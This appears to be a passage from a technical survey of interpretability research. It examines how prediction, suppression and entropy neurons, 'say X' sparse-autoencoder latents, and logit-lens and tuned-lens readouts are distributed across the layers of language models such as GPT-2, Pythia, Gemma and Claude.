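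The method also can't test rare words and names that have no single-token version, and those are the words that most need assembling.

### Why an early unit's logit effects reveal little

The final layer normalisation rescales the whole residual stream, so a neuron's direct effect depends on the size of its vector relative to everything else the layers have added. Lad and colleagues found that feed-forward outputs grow with depth and are largest near the end. An early neuron's vector is therefore likely to be a small part of the final stream and have a small direct effect.

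The first layer's indirect effects, through later layers, can be much larger than its direct effect on the output. When Lad and colleagues deleted the first layer, the models' predictions became close to useless, while deleting a middle layer did little damage. They describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which the rest of the network depends on.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* when they zeroed only the universal neurons in one layer of GPT2-small at a time. Zeroing those in the first layer affected predictions by far the most. They also report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the total, changes predictions very little. That would be very surprising if true, so I would want to see a replication before relying on their comparison between the two groups.

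An early neuron can also have a clear function that isn't about tokens. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head has to attend somewhere even when nothing is relevant. Heads often attend to the marker at the beginning of the text, which carries no information about the text's content. For the median head in GPT2-medium, the vector it would write from this marker is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so attending to the marker almost switches the head off.

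Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that control this, using the weights:

score = write direction · (head's query weights, transposed × head's key vector for the marker)

A high score means that the neuron's output makes the head attend more to the marker. For head 0 in layer 5, the top neuron in layer 4 was neuron 3594 (L4.3594). When this neuron was active, removing only its contribution to the head's input made the head attend less to the marker and increased the head's output.

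Suppose a head gives equal scores to the marker and to one informative token, so each has a weight of 0.5. If a neuron raises the marker's score by 3, the informative token's weight drops to about 0.05. If the marker contributes almost nothing to the head's output, that output shrinks to about a tenth of its previous size.

Neither the list of tokens from a vocabulary projection of L4.3594 nor the text that triggers the neuron would show this effect on the head. Gurnee and colleagues give more examples of neurons that turn heads on or off in layers 14, 19 and 20, so this role isn't limited to early layers.

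## Late-layer neurons that predict and suppress tokens

Few layers separate a late neuron from the output, so more of its effect on the next token is direct. Vocabulary projection should therefore describe it better than it describes an early neuron. The first measurements compared the token a late neuron promotes with the token that follows its trigger in real text.

### Matching the promoted token to the text

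Geva and colleagues made this comparison in 2020 for all 65,536 neurons in their 16-layer model. For each neuron, they found the training text that activated it most. They then checked whether the next token in that text was also the top token in the neuron's vocabulary projection:

agreement rate = neurons whose top token comes next / all neurons in the layer

Hardly any neurons match in the lower ten layers, but from layer 11 the rate rises quickly to 3.5%, or about 143 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. The near-zero rate in the lower layers is a better baseline than drawing tokens at random from the vocabulary, which would give roughly one match per 65 layers. The random baseline is too low because a neuron that promotes a common word like "the" would often match by luck.

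Even at the peak, over 96% of neurons fail the test, but the test is strict. It uses one text per neuron and accepts only the top token. Geva and colleagues also picked out the 100 neurons whose projections put the most probability on a single token, and 97 of these were in layers 11 to 16. They checked each one against its 50 strongest triggers. For 46 of the neurons, the top token followed at least one trigger, but how often it did so varied a lot:

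| Layer | Top token | Triggers followed by it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | part | 92% | "owing in large part" |
| 16 | line | 84% | "one ship of the line" |
| 15 | each | 68% | "bees and wasps resemble each" |
| 12 | jail | 4% | "sentenced to twenty days in jail" |

The late neurons also had recognisable triggers. Graduate students looked at the 25 strongest triggers of ten neurons per layer and found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as texts that all end in "substitutes". From layer 10 they were more often about meaning, such as texts about TV shows, so a late neuron's trigger is more likely to be a kind of context than a particular token.

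A single neuron rarely determines what its layer contributes. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons are active on a typical text. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's combined output differs from the top token of every individual neuron in the layer.

Geva and colleagues also looked at cases where a feed-forward layer changed the model's top prediction for the next token. The new top prediction was rarely the token that the layer's own output ranked highest. They conjectured that the layer acts as a "veto" on the old prediction, letting another token replace it. This was an early hint that some neurons matter because of the tokens they suppress.

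### Coherent lists at every depth

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) studied only the promoted tokens, not the triggers. They sampled ten neurons per layer from the same 16-layer model and from the 12-layer GPT2. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least four of each neuron's top 30 tokens. One GPT2 neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

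In the 16-layer model, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to a pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. The figures for GPT2 were 37% and 16%. People evidently see some patterns in noise, but they saw many more in the real neurons. Every layer, including the early ones, had a substantial share of tokens that belonged to a pattern.

This is compatible with the near-zero agreement rates in the lower layers because the two tests measure different things. An early neuron might detect "school" and write more of the "school" direction, while a late neuron might predict "school". Both could have a coherent list of school words, but only the late neuron's list would match the next token.

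The 2022 paper also tested whether feed-forward layers work mainly by raising tokens or by lowering them. On 2,000 texts, Geva and colleagues took the ten neurons that contributed most in each layer and calculated their effects on two kinds of token. One had just become the leading candidate and would stay there until the end. The other had just lost the lead. These are the average results for GPT2-medium:

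| Token | Highest effect | Mean effect | Lowest effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the lead for good | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Loses the lead | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

The mean effect on tokens that lost the lead was near zero, so other tokens appear to have overtaken them without their being pushed down on balance. Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers work by promoting tokens.

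Layers 23 and 24, the last two in GPT2-medium, were an exception because some of their neurons strongly suppressed the leading candidate token. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme effects, both positive and negative, to 1.7% of the neurons. Some of these were late neurons that promote rare tokens, and the paper suggests that they pass on a finished prediction without changing its top tokens.

An intervention showed that the lists reflect, at least in part, how the neurons affect what the model writes. Geva and colleagues chose ten neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and held their activations at 3 while the model wrote. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 21.7 to 25.3.

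### Sorting neurons by the shape of their logit effects

Reading token lists is slow, and each neuron took the students about eight and a half minutes. Gurnee and colleagues replaced this with three statistics that a program can calculate for every neuron. If z is a neuron's logit effect on a token, μ is the mean of z over the vocabulary and σ is the square root of the variance, then:

variance = average of (z − μ)²

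skew = average of ((z − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴

Variance measures how widely the effects spread. Skew is positive when the extreme effects are mostly increases and negative when they are mostly decreases. Kurtosis is high when the effects on a few tokens lie very far from the rest. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, so people often subtract 3 and report the "excess kurtosis".

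For example, take a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and a neuron that raises ten of them by 1 and leaves the others alone. The mean is 0.01 and σ is about 0.0995, so each raised token is 0.99/0.0995, or about 9.95, standard deviations above the mean. The fourth power of 9.95 is about 9,800. Only ten tokens in 1,000 have this value and the others add almost nothing, so the kurtosis is about 98 and the excess kurtosis about 95. Two other simple neurons give very different results:

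| Effect on 1,000 tokens | Variance | Skew | Excess kurtosis | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raises 10 by 1 | 0.0099 | 9.8 | 95 | Prediction |
| Lowers 10 by 1 | 0.0099 | −9.8 | 95 | Suppression |
| Raises 500 by 1, lowers 500 by 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | Partition |

Gurnee and colleagues found clear examples of all three types in GPT2-medium. One prediction neuron promotes the whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. One suppression neuron suppresses tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. One partition neuron promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't, so it helps determine whether a new word starts.

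The statistics describe the shape of a neuron's effects but are a poor measure of their importance. If the first neuron in the table raised its ten tokens by 0.001 instead of 1, its skew and kurtosis would be the same. High kurtosis also doesn't guarantee that the affected tokens have anything in common. To check for that, Gurnee and colleagues ran the same automated tests they had used to label the neurons' triggers, this time on the logit effects. They found a clear interpretation for many of the universal neurons.

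### Where prediction and suppression neurons occur

In GPT2-medium, prediction neurons become more and more common after about the middle of the network, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found almost the same curve in all five training runs, and a similar one in Pythia models, which don't have tied embeddings. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of the three types.

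Lad and colleagues used the same criteria on 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Prediction neurons again appear around the midpoint and peak in number at about 85% of the model's depth, or around layer 41 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. Suppression neurons are most common in the final layers of every model.

Model families differ much more in their proportions of prediction and suppression neurons than in the depths at which these neurons appear. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons per layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. Lad and colleagues report that this is 5 to 8 times the density in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times the density in Pythia, so most late neurons in those two families belong to neither type. Phi models also perform unusually well for their size, but nobody has shown that the higher density is the reason.

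Lad and colleagues tested whether prediction neurons move the model towards its answer. They applied the logit lens to the residual stream after each layer and compared the resulting prediction with the final one using KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence hardly falls in the first half of the network, then drops as prediction neurons become common. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models, and its divergence falls more slowly.

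This is weak evidence that the neurons cause the change. Many other things change at the same depth, and both measurements use the unembedding matrix. If late layers write vectors that align better with that matrix, there will appear to be more prediction neurons and the distance will fall.

From about 90% of the way through the model, prediction neurons become rarer, but the distance keeps falling, in some models faster than before. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons become more important here. These could make the model more certain by suppressing unlikely candidates, or less certain by suppressing the leading one. In some Pythia models certainty falls in the last layers, so the common description of this stage as "sharpening" doesn't always fit.

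Gurnee and colleagues revise the earlier conclusion that feed-forward layers build predictions by promoting concepts. They restrict the claim to late layers and add that these layers also suppress concepts.

### Why suppression neurons fire before the tokens they suppress

Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that suppress a set of tokens, such as years, activate far more often when the next token belongs to that set than when it doesn't. They think these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain.

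A made-up example shows how this can help the model. Suppose that 1% of all tokens are years, and that a suppression neuron fires at 1% of positions, all after phrases like "back in", where a year follows 40% of the time. The neuron fires before 40% of all years but before only about 0.6% of other tokens. If the earlier layers give years a total probability of 60% in these contexts, the model is overconfident, and the neuron can correct the probability to 40% by lowering the logits of all years by about 0.8.

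The correction makes the prediction worse when a year follows but better in the other 60% of cases. The average training loss for this year-or-not prediction falls from 0.75 to 0.67.

The texts that activate the neuron would suggest that it predicts years, but its direct effect is to make years less likely. A label based only on those texts would correctly connect the neuron to years but get the direction of its effect wrong.

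Gurnee and colleagues also found many neurons of both types for the same set of tokens. They propose an ensemble hypothesis, in which each neuron roughly estimates whether the next token is, for example, a year, and the model adds these estimates. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the average of 16 equally good estimates would have a quarter of the error of a single estimate.

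A model might have several similar neurons for other reasons. GPT2 models train with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Splitting a write direction of length 2 between two identical neurons, each with length 1, would cut the penalty from 4 to 2. The neurons might also respond to the same common triggers but different rare ones. Gurnee and colleagues found very few neurons with almost identical weights, which counts against simple copying but doesn't rule out different rare triggers.

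Lad and colleagues tested the ensemble hypothesis with the suffix "-ing". They collected equal numbers of texts where the next token was "ing" and texts where it wasn't, with 24 tokens of context before it. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to tell the two kinds of text apart. Some probes used one neuron and others a group of the best ones.

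- The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons, and were about as accurate as the model itself.
- Groups did better than any single neuron, and groups of prediction neurons did better than the model.

The success of single suppression neurons fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding well, because a neuron that fires mostly before "ing" is a good detector of "ing" even if it lowers that token's score.

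The results for groups are less informative. A probe with more inputs will usually do better, whether or not the model combines them in the same way. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because it must select from about 50,000 tokens while the probe makes a yes-or-no prediction. A stronger test would check whether the neurons' errors are independent, and whether removing several neurons damages the model's predictions of "ing" more than removing one.

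### Entropy neurons

Some late neurons affect the output without favouring any tokens. One is neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT2-medium (L23.945), described earlier, which makes the model less certain through the final layer normalisation. Gurnee and colleagues found it by looking for neurons with unusually large weights. They reasoned that because weight decay penalises large weights, neurons that keep them should do something useful. Most turned out to be uninteresting, but L23.945 had the 15th-largest weights in the model and the lowest variance in logit effects of any neuron.

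For example, suppose the stream has length 10 and would give three tokens logits of 4, 2 and 0. The neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to the stream and to all the unembedding vectors. The total length is now √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20, so normalisation shrinks everything twice as much as before:

| | Logits | Probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the neuron | 4, 2, 0 | 87%, 12%, 2% |
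| With the neuron | 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% |

The order of the tokens stays the same, but the entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, rises. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call L23.945 an entropy neuron.

Neuron L23.945 was compared with 20 random neurons from the last two layers by fixing their activations at various values. Even when L23.945 greatly increased the entropy, the rank of the correct token hardly changed. The extra uncertainty made the predictions better or worse depending on whether the model had been overconfident.

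A neuron in the previous layer, L22.2882, writes in almost the opposite direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.886. Raising its activation made the model more certain. GPT2-small has a similar pair with even stronger effects, so such pairs are probably not specific to one model.

It's less clear how the model uses these neurons in ordinary text, because the experiments forced their activations to chosen values. Gurnee and colleagues also noticed cases where raising the entropy neuron's activation reduced the entropy. Even so, counts of prediction and suppression neurons can miss late neurons that affect the output in this way.

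### How the pattern develops during training

The concentration of distinctive logit effects in later layers seems to come from learning rather than from the architecture. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) tracked the kurtosis of neurons' vocabulary projections while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained, and concluded that the model learns high kurtosis and that it is not an artefact. Kurtosis rose sharply early in training, and the high values became concentrated in the middle and final layers.

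The result rules out an artefact that would already appear with untrained weights. It doesn't settle Geva and colleagues' doubt about whether early layers share a vector space with the output, because training could produce that difference too.

Avrahamy and colleagues also provide evidence that kurtosis identifies meaningful neurons. They examined neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts, and whose removal makes a model worse at producing knowledge about those concepts. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

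Low kurtosis is harder to interpret because a neuron may promote several sets of tokens at once. In the earlier example with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a neuron that raises 25 unrelated sets of ten tokens by 1 has an excess kurtosis of about −0.7, while a neuron that raises only one set has 95. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore search for directions close to a neuron's weights that have higher kurtosis, and treat these as separate components of the neuron. The method works best in middle and late layers. If the components are real, counting only high-kurtosis neurons underestimates how much of a late layer promotes or suppresses particular tokens.

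In the gated feed-forward layers of newer models, which Avrahamy and colleagues study, a neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream, so its activation can be strongly negative. A negative activation reverses the neuron's effects on the logits, so a neuron whose weights look like those of a prediction neuron then suppresses its tokens. This reversal flips the sign of the skew but doesn't change the kurtosis. Telling prediction from suppression in gated models therefore requires activations as well as weights.

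### The same statistics for dictionary latents

Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied the three statistics to the decoder directions of SAE latents. Their dictionaries cover the residual stream of GPT2-small, and their analysis focuses on layer 8 of 12. They describe four groups:

| Group | Shape of the logit effects | What the latents do |
| --- | --- | --- |
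| Local context | Very high kurtosis, low spread | Promote a few tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | High skew, moderate spread | Promote larger sets, such as digits or verb forms |
| Suppression | Negative skew, low kurtosis | Lower a set of tokens |
| Partition | Large spread, low kurtosis | Separate tokens by an initial space or capital letter |

These groups of latents don't quite match the neuron types. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis, but suppression latents have low kurtosis. Bloom and Lin are also unsure where to separate suppression latents from partition latents. They give no exact thresholds for the groups and don't count the latents in each.

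They also developed a test for whether a latent promotes a given set of tokens:

1. Rank the whole vocabulary by the latent's logit effects.
2. Go down the list, increasing a running total at each token in the set and decreasing it at every other token.
3. Look for a large peak in the total, which means the set is concentrated near the top.

In the tests of verb forms, latent 5382 had the highest score, for the set of verbs ending in "-ing". The set also included "Ring", "String" and "Viking" because the software that tagged the words had mistaken them for verbs. The latent didn't promote these three, so its effect depends on grammar, not just spelling.

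A latent that promotes a coherent list of tokens isn't necessarily predicting them. Latent 18206 promotes girls' names, but it also often fires on girls' names, especially on their second token. For example, it fires on "ole" when that token completes "Carole", but not on "ole" alone. Bloom and Lin suspect that the latent helps join tokens into a name, and note that GPT2's tied embeddings make this hard to distinguish from predicting a name.

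They plotted skew and kurtosis for every layer but didn't study the other layers in detail. They showed that latents can have logit effects much like those of prediction and partition neurons, but not whether suppression latents also become more common at the very end of the network.

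## Late-layer latents that mean "say X"

Circuit tracing follows the connections between latents on a particular prompt, which can help show whether a latent predicts the tokens it promotes. A list of those tokens can't show this. Ameisen and colleagues label a latent "say X" when its main role in such a circuit is to make the model produce X next. X can be one token, as in "say DAG", or a group, as in "say a sport" and "say a number ending in 5".

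Ideally, a "say X" latent would fire on texts that have nothing in common except that X is likely to come next. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No latent fired on all twelve, and the latents seemed to become more specific as the dictionary grew. They still depend on the input, so a more accurate label would be "say 'during' in this kind of sentence".

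The texts that activate a latent can also suggest the wrong label. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one latent responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a latent of this kind for one that represents sums ending in 5. Checking its logit effects might not have revealed the mistake, because it also directly promotes numbers ending in 5. Unlike these latents, a real "say a number ending in 5" latent also responds to 7 + 8, and it receives input from the latents for both pairs of final digits.

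### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trace how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They use an attribution graph. Its nodes include the latents active on the prompt, and its edges show how much each latent contributes to later latents and to the score of the output token. They group latents with similar roles by hand, which gives a short path:

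1. Latents that detect "Dallas" activate latents for Texas, a word that isn't in the prompt.
2. Latents that detect "capital" activate "say a capital" latents.
3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" latents activate "say Austin" latents, which promote "Austin".

To test the graph on the model itself, they inhibited some groups of latents by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation. They also replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland.

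| Latents | Role | Intervention | New completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Dallas" | Detect a word | Inhibit | Other state capitals |
| "Texas" | Hold an intermediate fact | Replace with "California" | Sacramento |
| "say a capital" | Promote a kind of answer | Inhibit | Words that aren't capitals |

Inhibiting "Dallas" also weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", as the graph predicts. This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, although Lindsey and colleagues report that a shortcut works alongside it. The example is one of their successes, and they estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

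The "Texas" latents represent a fact that the model uses but doesn't say. Other intermediate latents also promote an output directly. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the latents for 4 + 5 promote "9" by default, but they also feed later latents that use the 9 to reach 27. Someone looking only at their logit effects could mistake them for "say 9" latents, although the model shouldn't say 9 here.

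### One layer to read from, many to write to

Both papers use a cross-layer transcoder, so each latent has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. If x is the residual stream at layer k, the latents that read there have activations

a(k) = σ(E(k) x)

where σ sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The transcoder then rebuilds the feed-forward output at layer m from the latents of that layer and all earlier ones:

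rebuilt output(m) = D(1→m) a(1) + D(2→m) a(2) + … + D(m→m) a(m)

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most activations at zero. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 17 feed-forward layers. A latent has 17 write directions if it reads at the first of these layers, but only one if it reads at the last.

For example, suppose a latent reads at layer 3 of a five-layer model and has an activation of 1. Its layer 3 vector has no effect on the score of "Austin", its layer 4 vector adds 0.5, and its layer 5 vector adds 2. The latent's direct effect on "Austin" is 2.5, and 80% of it comes from layer 5. An attribution graph would still place the latent at layer 3, where it reads.

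Ameisen and colleagues found that some cross-layer latents write mainly to one or a few layers and others write strongly all the way to the last, with most somewhere in between. One possible reason for writing to many layers is that the residual stream vector grows longer with depth in many models. Normalisation divides by this length, so older information fades unless later layers amplify it, and a single cross-layer latent can represent all of that amplification.

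For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version replaces them with latents in layer 1. This simpler graph is easier to read, but it omits a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other. If the model works that way, the graph misrepresents its mechanism.

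The number of "say X" latents in each layer therefore depends on the dictionary. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent belongs to the layer where its trigger becomes detectable, even if it mostly promotes X in much later layers. With separate transcoders for each layer, essentially the same latent could appear in several layers and be counted in each.

### Where the "say X" latents are

In the "DAG" example, the latents in layer 13 and beyond that pass on the effect of "Analytics" are "say X" latents. They stand for one letter in its position ("say _A"), two letters ("say DA_") or the whole answer. Because they read at these layers, they can affect the output only at the same depth or later. Some groups of these latents are small and have little influence. "Say _A" contains a single latent, and reversing its activation barely changed the score of "DAG". It took five times that strength to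 produce a clear effect.

An automated analysis of the Dallas prompt in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B gives a rough count. It sorted 39 cross-layer latents and labelled 11 of them "say Austin":

| Layers | "Say Austin" latents |
| --- | --- |
| 7–12 | 3 |
| 13–18 | 5 |
| 19–22 | 3 |

Four "say capital" latents were in layers 12 to 20. This range is much wider than "late layers" suggests, perhaps partly because cross-layer latents can read from an early layer and write to later ones.

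The rule for the "say X" label excluded all latents below layer 7, so the count can't show whether such latents occur earlier. Seven latents in layer 0 fired most strongly on "is", the word before the answer, and only this rule kept them out of the "say X" group, though they probably just detect "is". The analysis also covers only the most influential latents on one prompt, and it classified them by the tokens they fired on, without intervening on the model.

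General "say X" latents can't come first, because a latent that reads two numbers directly can't fire on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also firing on a sum of 4 or 6. Its input is an amount for the first number plus an amount for the second, minus a threshold, and it fires when that input is above zero. If it fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the total of those two inputs is above zero. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, because they consist of the same four amounts, so at least one of them must also be above zero.

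A latent for "the sum is 5" therefore needs earlier latents that detect particular combinations. Ameisen and colleagues found this in how Haiku does addition, where almost no latent represents the full answer until the very last layers. The same reasoning should apply to any X that follows from several combinations of facts. But this argument requires only one earlier step, so it can't explain why these latents appear so late in the network.

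Translations provide indirect evidence about the distribution. Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs with their French and Chinese translations and measured how many latents fired on both versions of a text. They divided this number by the number that fired on either version:

overlap = latents active on both versions / latents active on at least one

Latents at the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were much less so. A latent that promotes particular tokens will usually be specific to a language, so this is consistent with output latents being concentrated near the end. But the measure doesn't distinguish latents that promote a word from those that detect one.

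The X in a "say X" latent can also be more abstract than a token. When asked for the opposite of "small", Haiku uses "say large" latents that work across languages. These promote the English words "large" and "big" more directly than their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on latents for saying a word in a particular language.

### Planned rhymes

A model that prepares a word well before writing it might be able to represent that word as an output in earlier layers. Lindsey and colleagues found such preparation in rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, latents for the rhyming sound had already activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit". These then activated "say rabbit" latents just before the final word.

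The plan also affects the rest of the line. The "rabbit" latents helped produce the word "like", and when the experimenters suppressed them, the model built the line towards "habit" instead. They also injected latents for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. When they varied the steering position, steering had an effect only at the line break. The evidence for planning is strong in these cases, but they found planned-word latents in only about half of the poems they investigated.

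The planned-word latents are active early in the text, at the line break, but they could be at any depth in the network, because every position passes through all the layers. They also don't fit the definition of "say X", because the word they represent isn't the next one. The "green" latent fires on the word "green" in many contexts, even when it's misspelled, so it looks like an ordinary word detector. At a line break it serves as a plan, and separate "say" latents produce the word when the model reaches the rhyme.

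Planned rhymes are therefore compatible with late "say X" latents. They also show that a latent can determine a word the model outputs later without making that word likely to come next. An output score based on the next token would miss this effect.

### Words the model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) examines how words that a model could say appear at different depths in newer Claude models. It uses one direction per vocabulary token at each layer instead of dictionary latents. To find these directions, the paper measures how a small change to the residual stream affects the final stream at the same position and later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

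J = average of (change in the final stream / change in the stream at this layer)

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by the matrix J gives the direction for each token. The direction for "spider" represents a general tendency to say "spider" now or later. The paper calls this method the Jacobian lens. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, as if the remaining layers changed nothing.

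In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts fall into three ranges:

| Relative depth | What the lens shows |
| --- | --- |
| Up to about 38% | Almost nothing readable |
| About 38% to 92% | Concepts that persist across several tokens, including ones the model never says |
| After about 92% | Mostly the next token |

In one example, the model copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. When it was partway through "crookedly", the top word was "orange" across a range of layers, but the last few layers showed "edly", the rest of the word. On the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 showed the intermediate result 21 at about 71% of its depth and 42 roughly eight percentage points later. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers.

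The words in the middle range affect what the model does. One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5. They took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers themselves, by a median of about 17% of its depth. In a couplet the model had planned to end with "fight", changing the planned word to "light" also changed the next word from "coming" to "morning".

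These results show that a model can be ready to say X without saying it next. When the experimenters added the direction for "lightning" to the user's message, the model named lightning when it reported an injected thought, but didn't say the word earlier in its reply. A model can therefore represent possible outputs by the middle layers, though it selects the next token near the final layer.

The boundaries are less certain. At the final layer, the lens agrees with the model's prediction by construction, so only the depth at which agreement rises is informative. The lack of readable words in the first third could mean that the lens fails there, as *Verbalizable Representations* acknowledges. The paper checks this boundary without the lens by blending the embeddings of two country names in ordinary sentences. The residual stream changes gradually with the blend in the early layers, but from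 about 38% of the model's depth, it switches sharply from one country to the other. This is evidence of a real change at that depth, but it doesn't rule out sayable words in earlier layers.

The three ranges also can't replace a count of "say X" latents. Only a small fraction of sparse-autoencoder latents have write directions that align with the lens's token directions. Even in the middle range, the lens accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream beyond what random directions would explain.

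## How much of the pattern comes from projecting onto the vocabulary

Much of the evidence that output-tuned units appear in later layers depends on multiplying write directions by the unembedding matrix. Arad and colleagues use this projection to choose the 20 tokens used in both of their scores, and Gurnee and colleagues use it to calculate the skew and kurtosis of a neuron's effects. If the projection works better in some layers than in others, these measures could change with depth even if the units didn't.

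### Tied embeddings

Gemma 2 and GPT-2 use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them. In the first layers, the residual stream consists largely of the current token's embedding, so an SAE latent that helps reconstruct it often writes part of that embedding back. Because the matrix is shared, the latent's projection onto the vocabulary tends to be highest for the token that activated it.

For example, suppose a latent fires on "ice" and writes the embedding of "ice", which is (2, 1, 0). We can project this direction in a model with tied embeddings and in one with a separate unembedding matrix:

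| Token | Tied unembedding | Projection | Separate unembedding | Projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ice | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | (0, 1, 2) | 1 |
| cream | (1, 0, 2) | 2 | (2, 0, 1) | 4 |
| the | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |

If the list has one token, the latent's input score is 1 in the tied model and 0 in the other, although its trigger and write direction are the same in both.

Tying can also lower early output scores. In the tied model, the latent scores well only if amplifying it makes the model repeat "ice", whereas in the other model it would score well for producing "cream", a likely continuation. Tied embeddings could therefore contribute to the high input scores and low output scores in Gemma 2's early layers.

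For neurons, tying the input and output embeddings should weaken the pattern. Early neurons that write back the token that activates them would have a sharp peak in their logit effects, so they would look like prediction neurons. But prediction neurons become common only after the middle of GPT2-medium. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same results in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

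Pythia models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, which you can confirm from the size of the smallest of the five, Pythia-410M. Its 24 layers of width 1,024 contain about 302 million weights, and one matrix for its 50,304 tokens contains about 52 million. Two such matrices bring the total to about 405 million, which fits the model's name, while one would bring it to only about 354 million.

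The Pythia check never compares the promoted tokens with the triggers, so it doesn't test the input score. The closest test is Liu and Deng's analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, where early latents had clear triggers but hardly any coherent lists of promoted tokens. The high early input scores in Gemma 2 therefore probably depend on weight tying, though the triggers themselves don't.

Tying may also affect what the logit lens shows when applied to the residual stream. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) applied the logit lens to BLOOM and OPT-125M, which both have tied embeddings. In more than half of the layers, its top token was often the input token instead of a plausible continuation. But the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, which also has tied embeddings, so tying can't be the only cause.

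### Coordinates that change with depth

Early layers might represent an upcoming word in a direction that the unembedding matrix doesn't map to that word, and later layers might then convert it into one that the matrix does. In that case, a "say ice" latent in an early layer would project to unrelated tokens and get a low output score. Geva and colleagues raised this doubt about the lower layers of their model in 2020.

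For example, suppose an early layer represents "ice" along the first axis of a two-dimensional stream, and the unembedding vector for "ice" is (0, 1). A stream of (3, 0) gives "ice" a score of 0. If we swap the two axes first, the stream becomes (0, 3) and the score is 3.

The tuned lens learns a correction like this for each layer:

scores = unembedding × normalise(A × stream + b)

The matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer, and the vector b accounts for what the later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues start with A as the identity matrix, then keep the model fixed and train A and b to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. For a unit's write direction, only A matters, since b is the same whatever the unit writes.

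"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" shows that the coordinates of the residual stream change from layer to layer. It compares how the stream's dimensions vary together at each layer of Pythia-12B. After two dimensions with extreme values were removed, the similarity between two layers fell steadily as the distance between them grew. Corrections trained for one layer worked well on neighbouring layers but less well on distant ones.

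The uncorrected lens can be badly wrong. On a sample text, it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. It also favoured some tokens regardless of the text. In most layers, its average prediction differed from the model's by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the average predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

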